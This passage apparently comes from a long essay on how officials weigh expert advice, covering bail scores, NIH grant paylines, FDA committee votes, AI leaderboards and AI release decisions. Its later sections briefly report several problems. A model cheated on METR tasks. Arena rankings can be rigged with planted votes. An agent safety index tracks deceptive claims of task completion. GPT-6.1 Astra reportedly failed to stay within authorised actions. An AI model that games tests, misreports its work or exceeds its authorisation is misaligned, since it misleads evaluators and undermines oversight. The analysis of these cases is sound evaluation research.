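The form of the advice is one likely reason. The admissions score was a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and did not recommend a decision, while Kentucky's judges received an explicit recommendation and had to give a reason for rejecting it. Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that judges gave longer sentences when the recommended sentence was miscalculated too high and shorter ones when it was miscalculated too low. Arbitrary differences in advice thus affected sentences but had little effect on admissions. However, courts and universities differ in many other ways, and no study in this group varied only the form of the advice.

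Officials' own knowledge also helps if they use it well. Admissions officers had letters of recommendation that the algorithm lacked, and hotline workers had information from the call. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University in which advisers seem to have chosen about two-thirds of their interventions using information the algorithm did not have. The mid-Atlantic judges also had extra information, but most drew the wrong conclusions from it.

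Judges in Kentucky and in the mid-Atlantic city made bail decisions within minutes and still rejected many recommendations. This does not fit well with the prediction, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, that a heavy workload makes officials defer to advice. A hurried judge may instead rely on habit or on a striking detail of the case.

Fear of blame is also only a partial explanation. It could account for Kentucky judges' reluctance to release defendants without money bail. But the mid-Atlantic judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, which exposed them to blame for any crimes those defendants went on to commit.

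### From risk scores to panel rankings

These findings apply only partly to rankings based on judgment, such as a list of grant applications ordered by reviewers' marks. A risk score leaves out whatever nobody recorded, so a judge who speaks to the defendant may learn something the score could not include. Grant reviewers read the whole application and may already have considered what an official notices in it. If she overrides them after reading the same pages, she mostly adds one more opinion based on the same evidence. She has a stronger case if she knows something the reviewers did not, for example that another funder has already paid for the project.

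Experts on a panel can also object to being overridden. An official who overrides five named experts may have to explain her decision to them and may need their help next year, whereas a judge who ignores a risk score does not offend the people who produced it. Officials may therefore override panels less often than the field studies of scores suggest, even when they have equally good reasons.

It is also harder to measure whether such overrides help. Angelova and colleagues needed thousands of similar cases, many judges, near-random assignment and a legally defined outcome. A committee that decides on the release of a few AI systems each year has none of these. A funder may have enough applications, but it rarely learns what a rejected project would have achieved, and it does not usually assign applications to officials at random.

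The admissions study's method would transfer more easily, because it requires no right answer. A funder could rank the same applications by the Borda count and by pairwise majorities, randomly choose which order to show its officials, and see whether the applications that moved up won more money. But with only a few decisions a year, even a strong influence would be hard to detect.

Albright's distinction between a prediction and a recommendation also applies to panels. Reviewers' marks rank applications but do not show how many deserve money. When a funder sets a cutoff and advises its officials to fund every application above it, it adds a recommendation that the reviewers did not make, much as Kentucky did when it attached advice to an existing score.

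## Expert panels that rank and officials who decide: grants and medicines

About half of the institutes at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used such a cutoff, called a payline, until January 2026. NIH has combined reviewers' marks into scores for decades, and it spends over $30 billion a year on research outside its own laboratories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on some new medicines. At both agencies an official makes the final decision, so their records show how people with legal authority respond to judgment-based advice over many years.

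### From reviewers' scores to a director's decision

NIH's 27 institutes and centres receive about 80,000 grant applications a year. *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021), a report by the Office of Inspector General at NIH's parent department, HHS, describes how an application became a grant in 2018. Reviewers, most of them scientists from outside the government, marked it on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Each reviewer then gave an overall mark for the project's likely influence on its field. NIH averaged the overall marks into an impact score and, for many applications, also calculated a percentile showing how the application ranked against others.

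Staff at the funding institute ranked the applications by score or percentile and compared the list with the institute's priorities and budget. They could recommend moving an application up or down. An advisory council of scientists and members of the public then considered the applications and advised the institute's director, who decided.

Unlike the Borda count, an average of marks reflects how much better a reviewer thinks one project is than another. It still hides disagreement, since marks of 5, 5 and 2 have the same average as three marks of 4. To find the disagreement, the director has to read the written critiques that accompany the score.

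### A cutoff that worked as a default

According to NIH, institutes normally funded applications within the payline and funded others only in special cases. The payline thus made an advisory score the default basis for funding decisions. The department's policy also required an institute to justify in writing any decision to fund an application ahead of a better-ranked one, citing factors in the announcement that had invited applications.

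The inspectors sampled 540 grants that six institutes had awarded in 2018 and found that the institutes had funded 109 of them out of rank order. The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases had departed from the order for 67 of its 130 sampled grants, but the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke had done so for only 8 of its 184. In 72 of the 109 cases, the institutes had justified the choice in the file by citing the strengths of the research or the team. Another 22 files contained a brief statement with little reasoning, such as "High Program Priority. Opioid dependence.", and 15 contained no reason. The inspectors checked whether the files contained reasons but did not judge the science behind them.

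NIH's leaders kept no central record of these departures, so they had to ask each institute to search its files by hand. A record can reveal patterns across awards that might each look reasonable on their own. An earlier inspection found that the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences had passed over better-scoring applications for 14% of its grants on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, but for only 4% of its other grants. The difference suggested that the institute favoured the topic. It was entitled to do so, but the inspectors warned that frequent departures in one area could look improper.

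### The end of paylines

Under the Unified Funding Strategy, which NIH (2025) published in November 2025, institutes must not rely on paylines. The policy took effect with the council meetings of January 2026. Directors still decide, but they should now consider everything the reviewers wrote, along with their institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding, and the geographic spread of awards. NIH says it made the change because a payline uses only the score and may ignore the rest of the review.

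According to NIH's account of an August 2026 webinar, the agency's deputy director, Jon Lorsch, argued that the change makes peer review more important. He may be right if directors read the critiques closely. But critiques often mix praise with criticism, so a director can usually find support in them for a choice she has already made, which she had less room to do under a payline.

In early 2026, thirteen institute directors (Adams, Aklin and colleagues) wrote in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* that the strategy codifies what many institutes already did. They concede that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from their scores. They also promise to document internally why they fund each successful application, but make no such promise about applications with excellent scores that they pass over.

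NIH's account of the webinar gives no figures on awards, so it does not show whether institutes now follow the scores less closely. Anyone with the scores could check, even without a payline. If an institute funds 200 applications, an analyst can count how many fall outside the 200 best scores and compare the result with earlier years. The neurological institute is giving up a payline, whereas the dental institute's director writes that it has long decided without one. If paylines mattered, awards outside the best scores should rise more at the neurological institute. If they rise equally at both, the cause is probably something else, such as tighter budgets or instructions from above.

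### An order not to defer

NIH's policy cites Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, in a footnote to the sentence that forbids paylines. The order, which President Trump signed in August 2025, covers discretionary grants across the federal government. It lets agencies keep peer review if its recommendations are not "ministerially ratified, routinely deferred to, or otherwise treated as de facto binding". Senior political appointees must use their independent judgment. Before an agency issues an award, an appointee or a delegate must discuss the applications with the review panel or the programme's staff.

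On a favourable reading, the order returns decisions to the officials who are accountable for them. Federal regulations already called peer-review recommendations "advisory only and not binding on the awarding official", as the Good Science Project points out in defending awards that depart from reviewers' rankings. Where an institute followed its payline almost automatically, reviewers had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over public money, while officials had only formal authority. The order tries to give officials both.

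Critics think a check on political decisions has been lost. In *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*, Ginexi interprets the clause on independent judgment as letting political appointees override scientific peer review. In *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, she defends the principle that scientists decide what science gets funded. That principle was a custom, since directors always had the final say, but it made it hard to reward an ally or deny money to an unwelcome topic without leaving evidence. Senior NIH leaders have also in effect become advisers, because political reviews can hold up awards they have approved. The news site NOTUS reports in *‘Graveyard for Grants’* that this has happened to hundreds of awards, including grants on maternal health, contraceptives and drug abuse.

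The order supports both readings because it requires officials to use their own judgement but also specifies what they should favour. Awards must, where applicable, advance the president's policy priorities, and they may not promote what the order calls anti-American values. Agencies must apply the same principles to the criteria that reviewers use for scoring, so the order can change the ranking itself. It also provides for an annual review of awards and some way of holding the responsible officials to account. Because the review covers only awards, officials may face questions for funding a project that an appointee dislikes, but the excellent projects they turn down do not appear in it. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that one-sided penalties like this make people too cautious in one direction.

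A ban on routine deference is also hard to enforce sensibly, because careful agreement and rubber-stamping leave the same record. The easiest way for an appointee to prove her independence is to disagree, whether or not the panel was wrong. Written reasons for rejecting a recommendation would help an outsider tell whether she did so on the merits or to show independence, but the order does not require them.

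### How much the scores are worth

An official has less reason to defer to scores that depend heavily on who reviewed the application. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 proposals to the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 between 2009 and 2015, with an average of three reviewers per proposal. The highest overall score for a proposal averaged 4.0 and the lowest 2.7.

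A rough estimate from their figures is that about half of the variation in average scores may reflect which reviewers a proposal got. Scores for the same proposal have a variance of about 0.76, so an average of three scores has a variance of about 0.25 from the choice of reviewers alone. Average scores across all the proposals have a variance of about 0.48. The estimate treats reviewers as independent, so it does not include errors they share. A cutoff in such scores separates many proposals that the reviewers cannot reliably tell apart and that a selective ranking might leave tied. NIH's panels can discuss applications, which may make their scores more accurate or only more alike.

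Goldstein and Kearney summarise studies that disagree about whether NIH scores predict results. Li and Agha examined nearly 30 years of NIH's main research grants and found that projects with better percentiles had more publications and citations. Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that scores predicted results only among the very best percentiles. Lauer and colleagues found no link between scores and results at one institute after adjusting for grant size. These studies cover only funded projects, so they mostly compare good applications with very good ones. Scores may separate good applications from poor ones better than the studies can show.

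### Programme directors who choose against the scores

ARPA-E collects reviews but does not fund proposals in order of reviewers' scores. The National Academies explain that Congress gave the agency's programme directors discretion over which projects to recommend. The directors are technical experts on three-year terms, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations.

Goldstein and Kearney studied 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. If ARPA-E had funded only the proposals with the best average scores in each programme, 55% of these projects would have received nothing. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so their choices were only loosely related to the scores.

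Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. A high mark from one reviewer helped a proposal, while a low mark from another made no clear difference, so a proposal marked 5, 5 and 2 was more likely to be chosen than one marked 4, 4 and 4. Directors may have been deliberately correcting for a bias against novel ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically rely on a simple average, which puts such ideas at a disadvantage because they seldom get high marks from everyone.

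Unlike the reviewers, the directors also saw the applicants' replies to the reviews and every proposal in the programme. A typical reviewer had assessed only about six proposals. In a programme on batteries for electric vehicles, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals. If the nine best-scoring proposals had all relied on the same chemistry, they might all have failed for the same reason. A ranking that scores each proposal separately cannot account for this risk, but a director can reduce it by choosing different approaches.

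The low-scoring choices did about as well as the high-scoring ones. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant difference in how many projects led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. With so few projects, this is weak evidence of equality. For publications, the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better. One comparison also went against the directors: projects that would have lost out in a ranking by each proposal's lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. (Kearney discloses that he is an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.)

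The study also does not show what the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have achieved. If those would have done better than the low-scoring proposals the directors chose, departing from the scores led to worse results. The result still gives the directors some support, because their low-scoring choices should have done clearly worse if the scores had been a good guide and the directors had known nothing more. However, the outcomes cover at most six years, and ARPA-E hopes for a few large successes that may take decades.

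### Votes on new medicines

The FDA's advisory committees consist mainly of medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, and their votes do not bind it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later actions. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depends on whether the committee voted for or against approval and on when agreement is measured.

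| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA action matched the vote after one year | FDA action matched the vote by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes because the committee later voted on the same drug again.)

After one year, the FDA seems stricter than its advisers: it had not approved 22 of the drugs they supported and had approved 8 of those they opposed. By November 2022 it seems more lenient, because only 5 of the supported drugs remained unapproved and 20 of the opposed drugs had been approved. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings and found that the FDA tended to be stricter than its committees when they disagreed.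 The apparent conflict with the November 2022 figures arises because that study, according to Daval and colleagues, followed each decision for only one year.

Many of the later approvals hardly count as overrides. The FDA took a median of 700 days to approve a drug after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so new evidence may have appeared in the meantime. One committee advised waiting for trial results before extending the cancer drug pembrolizumab to a type of breast cancer, and the FDA approved the new use once it had them. With two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the FDA went against the advice and granted approval before the results came in. It rarely asked a committee to vote again. Six drugs won a favourable second vote after an unfavourable first one, but the FDA approved another 20 without such a vote.

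When the FDA departs from a committee's vote, it often explains that it considers more than the count. It says it gives more weight to the advisers' reasoning than to the vote totals, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*. This is sensible when a committee is split. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between the FDA and its advisers varied with how much the advisers agreed with one another. The drug volanesorsen, which the FDA had not approved by November 2022, had won its committee's support by only 12 votes to 8.

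An agreement rate of 88% does not show that the committees control the decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the FDA or predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency's own staff also review the evidence on each drug, so its officials are better placed to disagree than an NIH director who sees only a list of scores. The FDA may also arrange committees to get the answer it wants. About half of the voting members at a typical meeting are temporary. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that the FDA's actions matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5% of 88 meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

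The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee. If it does not refer a new drug to one, it must summarise its reasons in writing, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. The publication reports that the FDA consulted a committee on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but on only 6% of those it approved in 2021. The agreement rate covers only the drugs that a committee considered, so an agency can keep that rate high by not consulting advisers when it expects them to object. However, a fall in the number of meetings does not prove that it does this.

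### Explained, unexplained and politically directed departures

The reason an official gives for approving a drug against a panel's vote can show what influenced the decision. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite a negative vote, after a senior official overruled her own scientific team. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reports that she cited concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's survival. In 2021 the agency approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease after a nearly unanimous vote against it, and a congressional inquiry later criticised inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the company.

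The eteplirsen decision may have been wrong, but people can argue about whether a company's finances should count. They have no reasons to argue about for the 15 NIH grants with none on file, even though some of those grants may have been excellent choices. Forrest and colleagues add that the FDA has no explicit criteria for its decisions, which makes it hard to tell undue influence from legitimate discretion even when the agency explains itself.

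A political reason can be legitimate. An elected government may want more research on opioids, and reviewers have no special authority to say how much the country needs. The department's rule that justifications must refer to the funding announcement offers a workable test. If the announcement names the priority, applicants and reviewers know about it in advance, and an inspector can check whether the institute applied it to everyone. If an appointee blocks an award for a reason that appears only after the panel has scored it, applicants had no chance to respond to the priority, and it is hard to tell whether the reason is a policy or a grudge. The executive order allows both kinds of decision, since it has appointees apply the president's priorities to announcements and to individual awards.

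### Grants, medicines and AI systems

ARPA-E can reasonably fund a project that one reviewer loves and another dislikes, because a failure costs it the grant, about $2.4 million on average, while a success may be worth far more. An official who decides whether a company may release an AI system may have more to fear from a bad approval than to gain from a good one, so one very low mark for safety may matter more than one very high mark. A funder can also spread its money over rival approaches, but an official who must approve or reject a single system can't spread the risk that way.

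The FDA's decisions are a closer match, since each may let a harmful product reach the public. But its committees judge evidence from clinical trials, and by law they normally meet in public. A company that convenes its own panel to advise on a release can choose the members, the tests and whether to disclose the vote. The FDA can also wait for better evidence, because a drug that fails its first vote is still the same drug two years later. An AI developer will often have replaced its system by then, so advice to wait for more evidence may amount to advice against release.

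## Rankings of AI systems and decisions to release them

Developers replace AI systems so often that many people compare the systems on public leaderboards, which change as new results come in. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer or call a tie. Arena combines the votes into one ranking, a judgment-based aggregate with a very large panel that anyone can join.

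Nobody has to follow the ranking, but it can influence decisions before a system reaches the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model, each better at some tasks than others. A clear lead on a leaderboard can then tip the choice of which version to release.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams. It gives each AI model *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

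P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

Equal scores mean an even contest, and only the difference between two scores matters.

Suppose *i* and *j* have met 100 times, with 50 wins for *i*, 30 losses and 20 ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. That gives *i* 120 wins to *j*'s 80, or 60%. The score difference that makes this result most probable is the natural logarithm of 120/80, about 0.41, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.41)) is 0.60. If Arena dropped the ties instead, *i* would have won 62.5% of the remaining votes and would lead by 0.51.

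When there are many models, a computer looks for the scores that make all the votes most probable. These scores can be used to compare models that were never paired in a vote. If *j* also beats a third model, *k*, 60% of the time, then *i* leads *k* by 0.81, and the formula predicts that *i* would beat *k* 69% of the time.

That prediction assumes that all the models can be placed on a single line from weak to strong. Suppose voters in fact prefer *k* to *i* 60% of the time, perhaps because people ask different pairs different kinds of questions. If voters have judged each of the three pairs equally often, the method gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, although voters have a clear preference in each.

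When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks systems by total wins. On the five ballots about which system to inspect, it would therefore agree with the Borda count and put B ahead of A, but it would put A first if C and D were removed. Huang and colleagues cite a study of a similar weakness in leaderboards that use average win rates, a variant of the Borda count. A developer can raise a model's rank on these leaderboards by entering many slightly weaker models.

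### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation is exact, so every reversal they report is real, though the method may miss others.

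Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Such upsets matter a great deal because each vote pulls on a model's score by the gap between the result and the forecast. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95. One visitor with unusual taste can therefore outweigh many who voted as expected.

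| Ranking | Judges | Removals that changed first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | none (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

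These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be this fragile even when nobody disputes who won each game. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. A buyer who picked the worse one would have lost little, but there would have been almost no evidence for a headline announcing a new leader.

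Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are harder to overturn because experts judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, whose scores may be further apart. Huang and colleagues also find that rankings are easier to overturn when scores are close, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the experts.

They also asked another AI model, GPT-5.1, about the two decisive votes, and it judged both atypical of what users prefer. An operator who deleted votes for that reason after seeing which model they hurt would be choosing the winner, just as an official would be if she picked a voting rule after the ballots were in.

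People can also manipulate rankings. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. They also cite a finding that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer, and so knows which way to vote.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues analysed data on two million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions on Arena under false names. Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. This testing let a developer see the scores in private and publish only the best version.

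When a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good, because the developer has picked the luckiest. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

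Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose among scores benefits from this noise. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of one model will differ by about 12 points on average. The highest score among 27 identical copies would typically be about 22 points too high.

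The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage in practice. Singh and colleagues report conflicting figures from their simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the versions vary, which they chose themselves. Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new users vote. If the old votes stay in the calculation, however, the bias fades slowly, and half of it remains when there are as many new votes as old ones.

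Part of any gain from testing several versions is also legitimate. If the versions really differ, testing helps a developer find the one people like best, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should do this. The public would still need to know how many versions the developer tried in order to interpret the winning score. The programmer Simon Willison made this point when Arena first responded to the study. He was disappointed that the response did not address the unpublished scores, which would have helped people see how well developers were really doing.

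### Who gets the votes

Developers also learn from the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received about 20% of all Arena data and Google about 19%. When they trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks improved little. Arena responds that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI, so the result does not prove anything about its own leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train for this style of question without making its model better in general.

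Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.8% of the data, and that models whose developers publish the trained weights but not everything else received a further 29.7%. Their total of 38.5% is close to Arena's own figure of 40.9% for open models. Arena complained that the researchers had put the share for open models at only 8.8%, but that figure covers only the fully open-source ones.

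Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they say its poor treatment there prompted the study. Arena depends on the large developers for the models that attract visitors. Since both sides have an interest in the dispute, the experiment with identical copies is valuable because the argument based on it does not require trusting either one.

### What the operator changed

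Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private tests, retire models evenly, distribute contests more fairly, and list retired models. They had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired.

The September 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* of LMArena, as the operator was then called, adopted the last of these by promising a public list. Under the policy, a model tested before release would have only a preliminary score until enough new votes had come in. But the policy did not resolve the main complaint, because any developer could still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, with no fixed limit on the number of versions.

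A later version of the policy also addressed the risk that the model on the leaderboard might not be the one people could use. Under rules that Arena updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

Arena now also shows a rank spread beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst places the model could have given all the models' margins of error. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the scores, includes sample results that show why this helps. OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079, and the next five models listed are all within about 12 points of it, with margins of error that overlap o3's. A plain list would give these six models different ranks, although the votes hardly separate them.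 Like the selective rankings described earlier, a rank spread shows readers where the choice between models is still open, but it covers only chance variation in the votes and cannot correct for private tests.

### Panels of AI judges

Human votes take time to collect, so researchers increasingly use AI models as judges. An AI judge reads two answers and either picks the better one or scores each one. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by majority or average. In July 2026, Arena itself introduced what its *Product Changelog* calls AutoEvals. These rank models using AI systems based on millions of its users' past preferences.

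According to research reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), language models used as judges are sensitive to the order of the answers and tend to favour longer answers and their own. They also contradict themselves, particularly when the options are close in quality.

A panel can reduce errors that its members make independently. Shuffling the order of the answers spreads any bias toward a particular position evenly among them. But if every judge prefers long answers, adding more judges won't remove that preference. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges' errors are strongly correlated. At the level of correlation they found, a tenth judge would add almost nothing to a panel of nine.

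Adding a judge that makes different kinds of mistakes, such as a program that runs the code in an answer or an expert who checks its facts, improves advice more than adding more models trained on similar material.

Rankings by AI judges are not clearly harder to overturn than rankings by people. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the AI-judged ranking was slightly harder to overturn than the human-judged one on Chatbot Arena, but easier on MT-bench.

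### When a model ranks people

Pokharel and colleagues studied AI judges in a more serious setting, where the options are people waiting for help. They used records of homeless households in St Louis and of patients at a Boston emergency department. From each pair, a model picked the more vulnerable household or the patient a doctor should see first. The researchers then merged the answers into one list.

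They measured two kinds of consistency. The first concerns loops within a single run, in which a model puts patient *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a*. The coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − (number of loops)/(largest possible number of loops).

A judge with no loops scores ζ = 1. Five patients make ten groups of three, at most five of which can be loops, so a single loop lowers the score to 0.8.

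The second measure, Kendall's τ, compares the final lists from two runs. It is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated lists score about 0.

A judge can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. If it shuffles the patients at random and then answers in line with that order, it never contradicts itself, but its next list will be different. Another judge may produce the same list every time even though its answers contain many loops. The table shows both measures for three groups.

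| Group | Llama: ζ, τ | DeepSeek: ζ, τ | Qwen: ζ, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 homeless families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| 561 homeless young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Llama's answers contradicted each other least in every group. Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that Qwen gave the most stable lists, but only the result for families clearly supports this. For young people and emergency patients, Qwen's lead over Llama on τ is less than 0.003, which is too small to matter.

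Qwen's two lists of the families ordered about 3.5% of pairs differently, and Llama's about 6%. Either difference could change who gets a place when a shelter has few. Some of this instability comes from the method, because each run covered only about 40% of the possible pairs, newly chosen each time. The researchers therefore suggest a small test before anyone uses such a ranking, in which the judge compares all 435 pairs of 30 cases and ζ is calculated from the answers. If ζ is low, the judge's answers contradict each other, and asking more questions will not fix that. If ζ is high but the lists still vary from run to run, asking about more pairs should help.

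The share of loops stayed about the same as the researchers added more people, but this does not rule out the Bradley-Terry model. Adding more families from the same city packs people more closely along the same scale, and the Bradley-Terry model then also predicts a steady share of loops. The researchers argue that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley-Terry pattern because loops should become rarer under it. However, their simulation stretches the scale with each new person, so most pairs end up far apart and easy to judge.

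All three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the large systems an agency might use in late 2026. More importantly, neither measure shows whether a ranking is right. A model that always put older patients last would do well on both. Some answers also named one person in the required form but gave reasons for choosing the other, a contradiction that a caseworker who read only the final list would miss. The researchers used a second AI model to work out which person was meant.

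### One system, several scores

Tests with right answers avoid some of these difficulties, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

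All three figures describe the same model, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that. The right rule for scoring cheated tasks depends on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do the work should count a cheated task as a failure. An official worried about what the model might do unsupervised may care more about the cheating itself, which none of the three figures measures.

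The software used to test a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard test software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The first score is the fair one for comparing Astra with its rivals, since all of them can use the standard software. The second may be more relevant to a decision about release, because users could combine the model with similar tools. A committee that sees only one score may not have the one it needs for its decision.

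A badly designed measure can also reward the wrong thing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that its "steerability" score for AI agents used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would have scored higher than one that made two and fixed one. Arena changed the calculation on 30 September 2026 because the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it. In October it added an index of agents' safety, based on unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. The index's weights reflect somebody's view of how bad each fault is, so an official who uses the index also relies on that view.

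### Who decides on a release

The three leading developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyberattack, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Experts advise on whether it has, and senior people at the company decide. None of the frameworks uses a leaderboard or a vote to decide on a release.

Company frameworks divide the roles of advising and deciding differently. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who are to seek comments from experts first and inform the board afterwards. Google DeepMind's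 *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 leaves approval to company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council.

AI companies keep changing these rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules too. A company that writes its own rules can change how much weight it gives its advisers' views, whereas the FDA cannot amend the law under which it approves medicines.

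In the terms used for the food charity, the experts are advisory and the company is the authorised decision-maker. A threshold works more like a default, since crossing it triggers safeguards unless somebody decides otherwise. An expert group whose finding that a model has crossed the threshold is binding in practice therefore has more authority than one that recommends for or against a release, even if the framework describes both as advisers.

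### Two decisions seen from outside

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

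Near the end of the month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision evidently did not cover every model of that generation, since Arena added GPT-6.1 Sol to its AI agent leaderboard in October.

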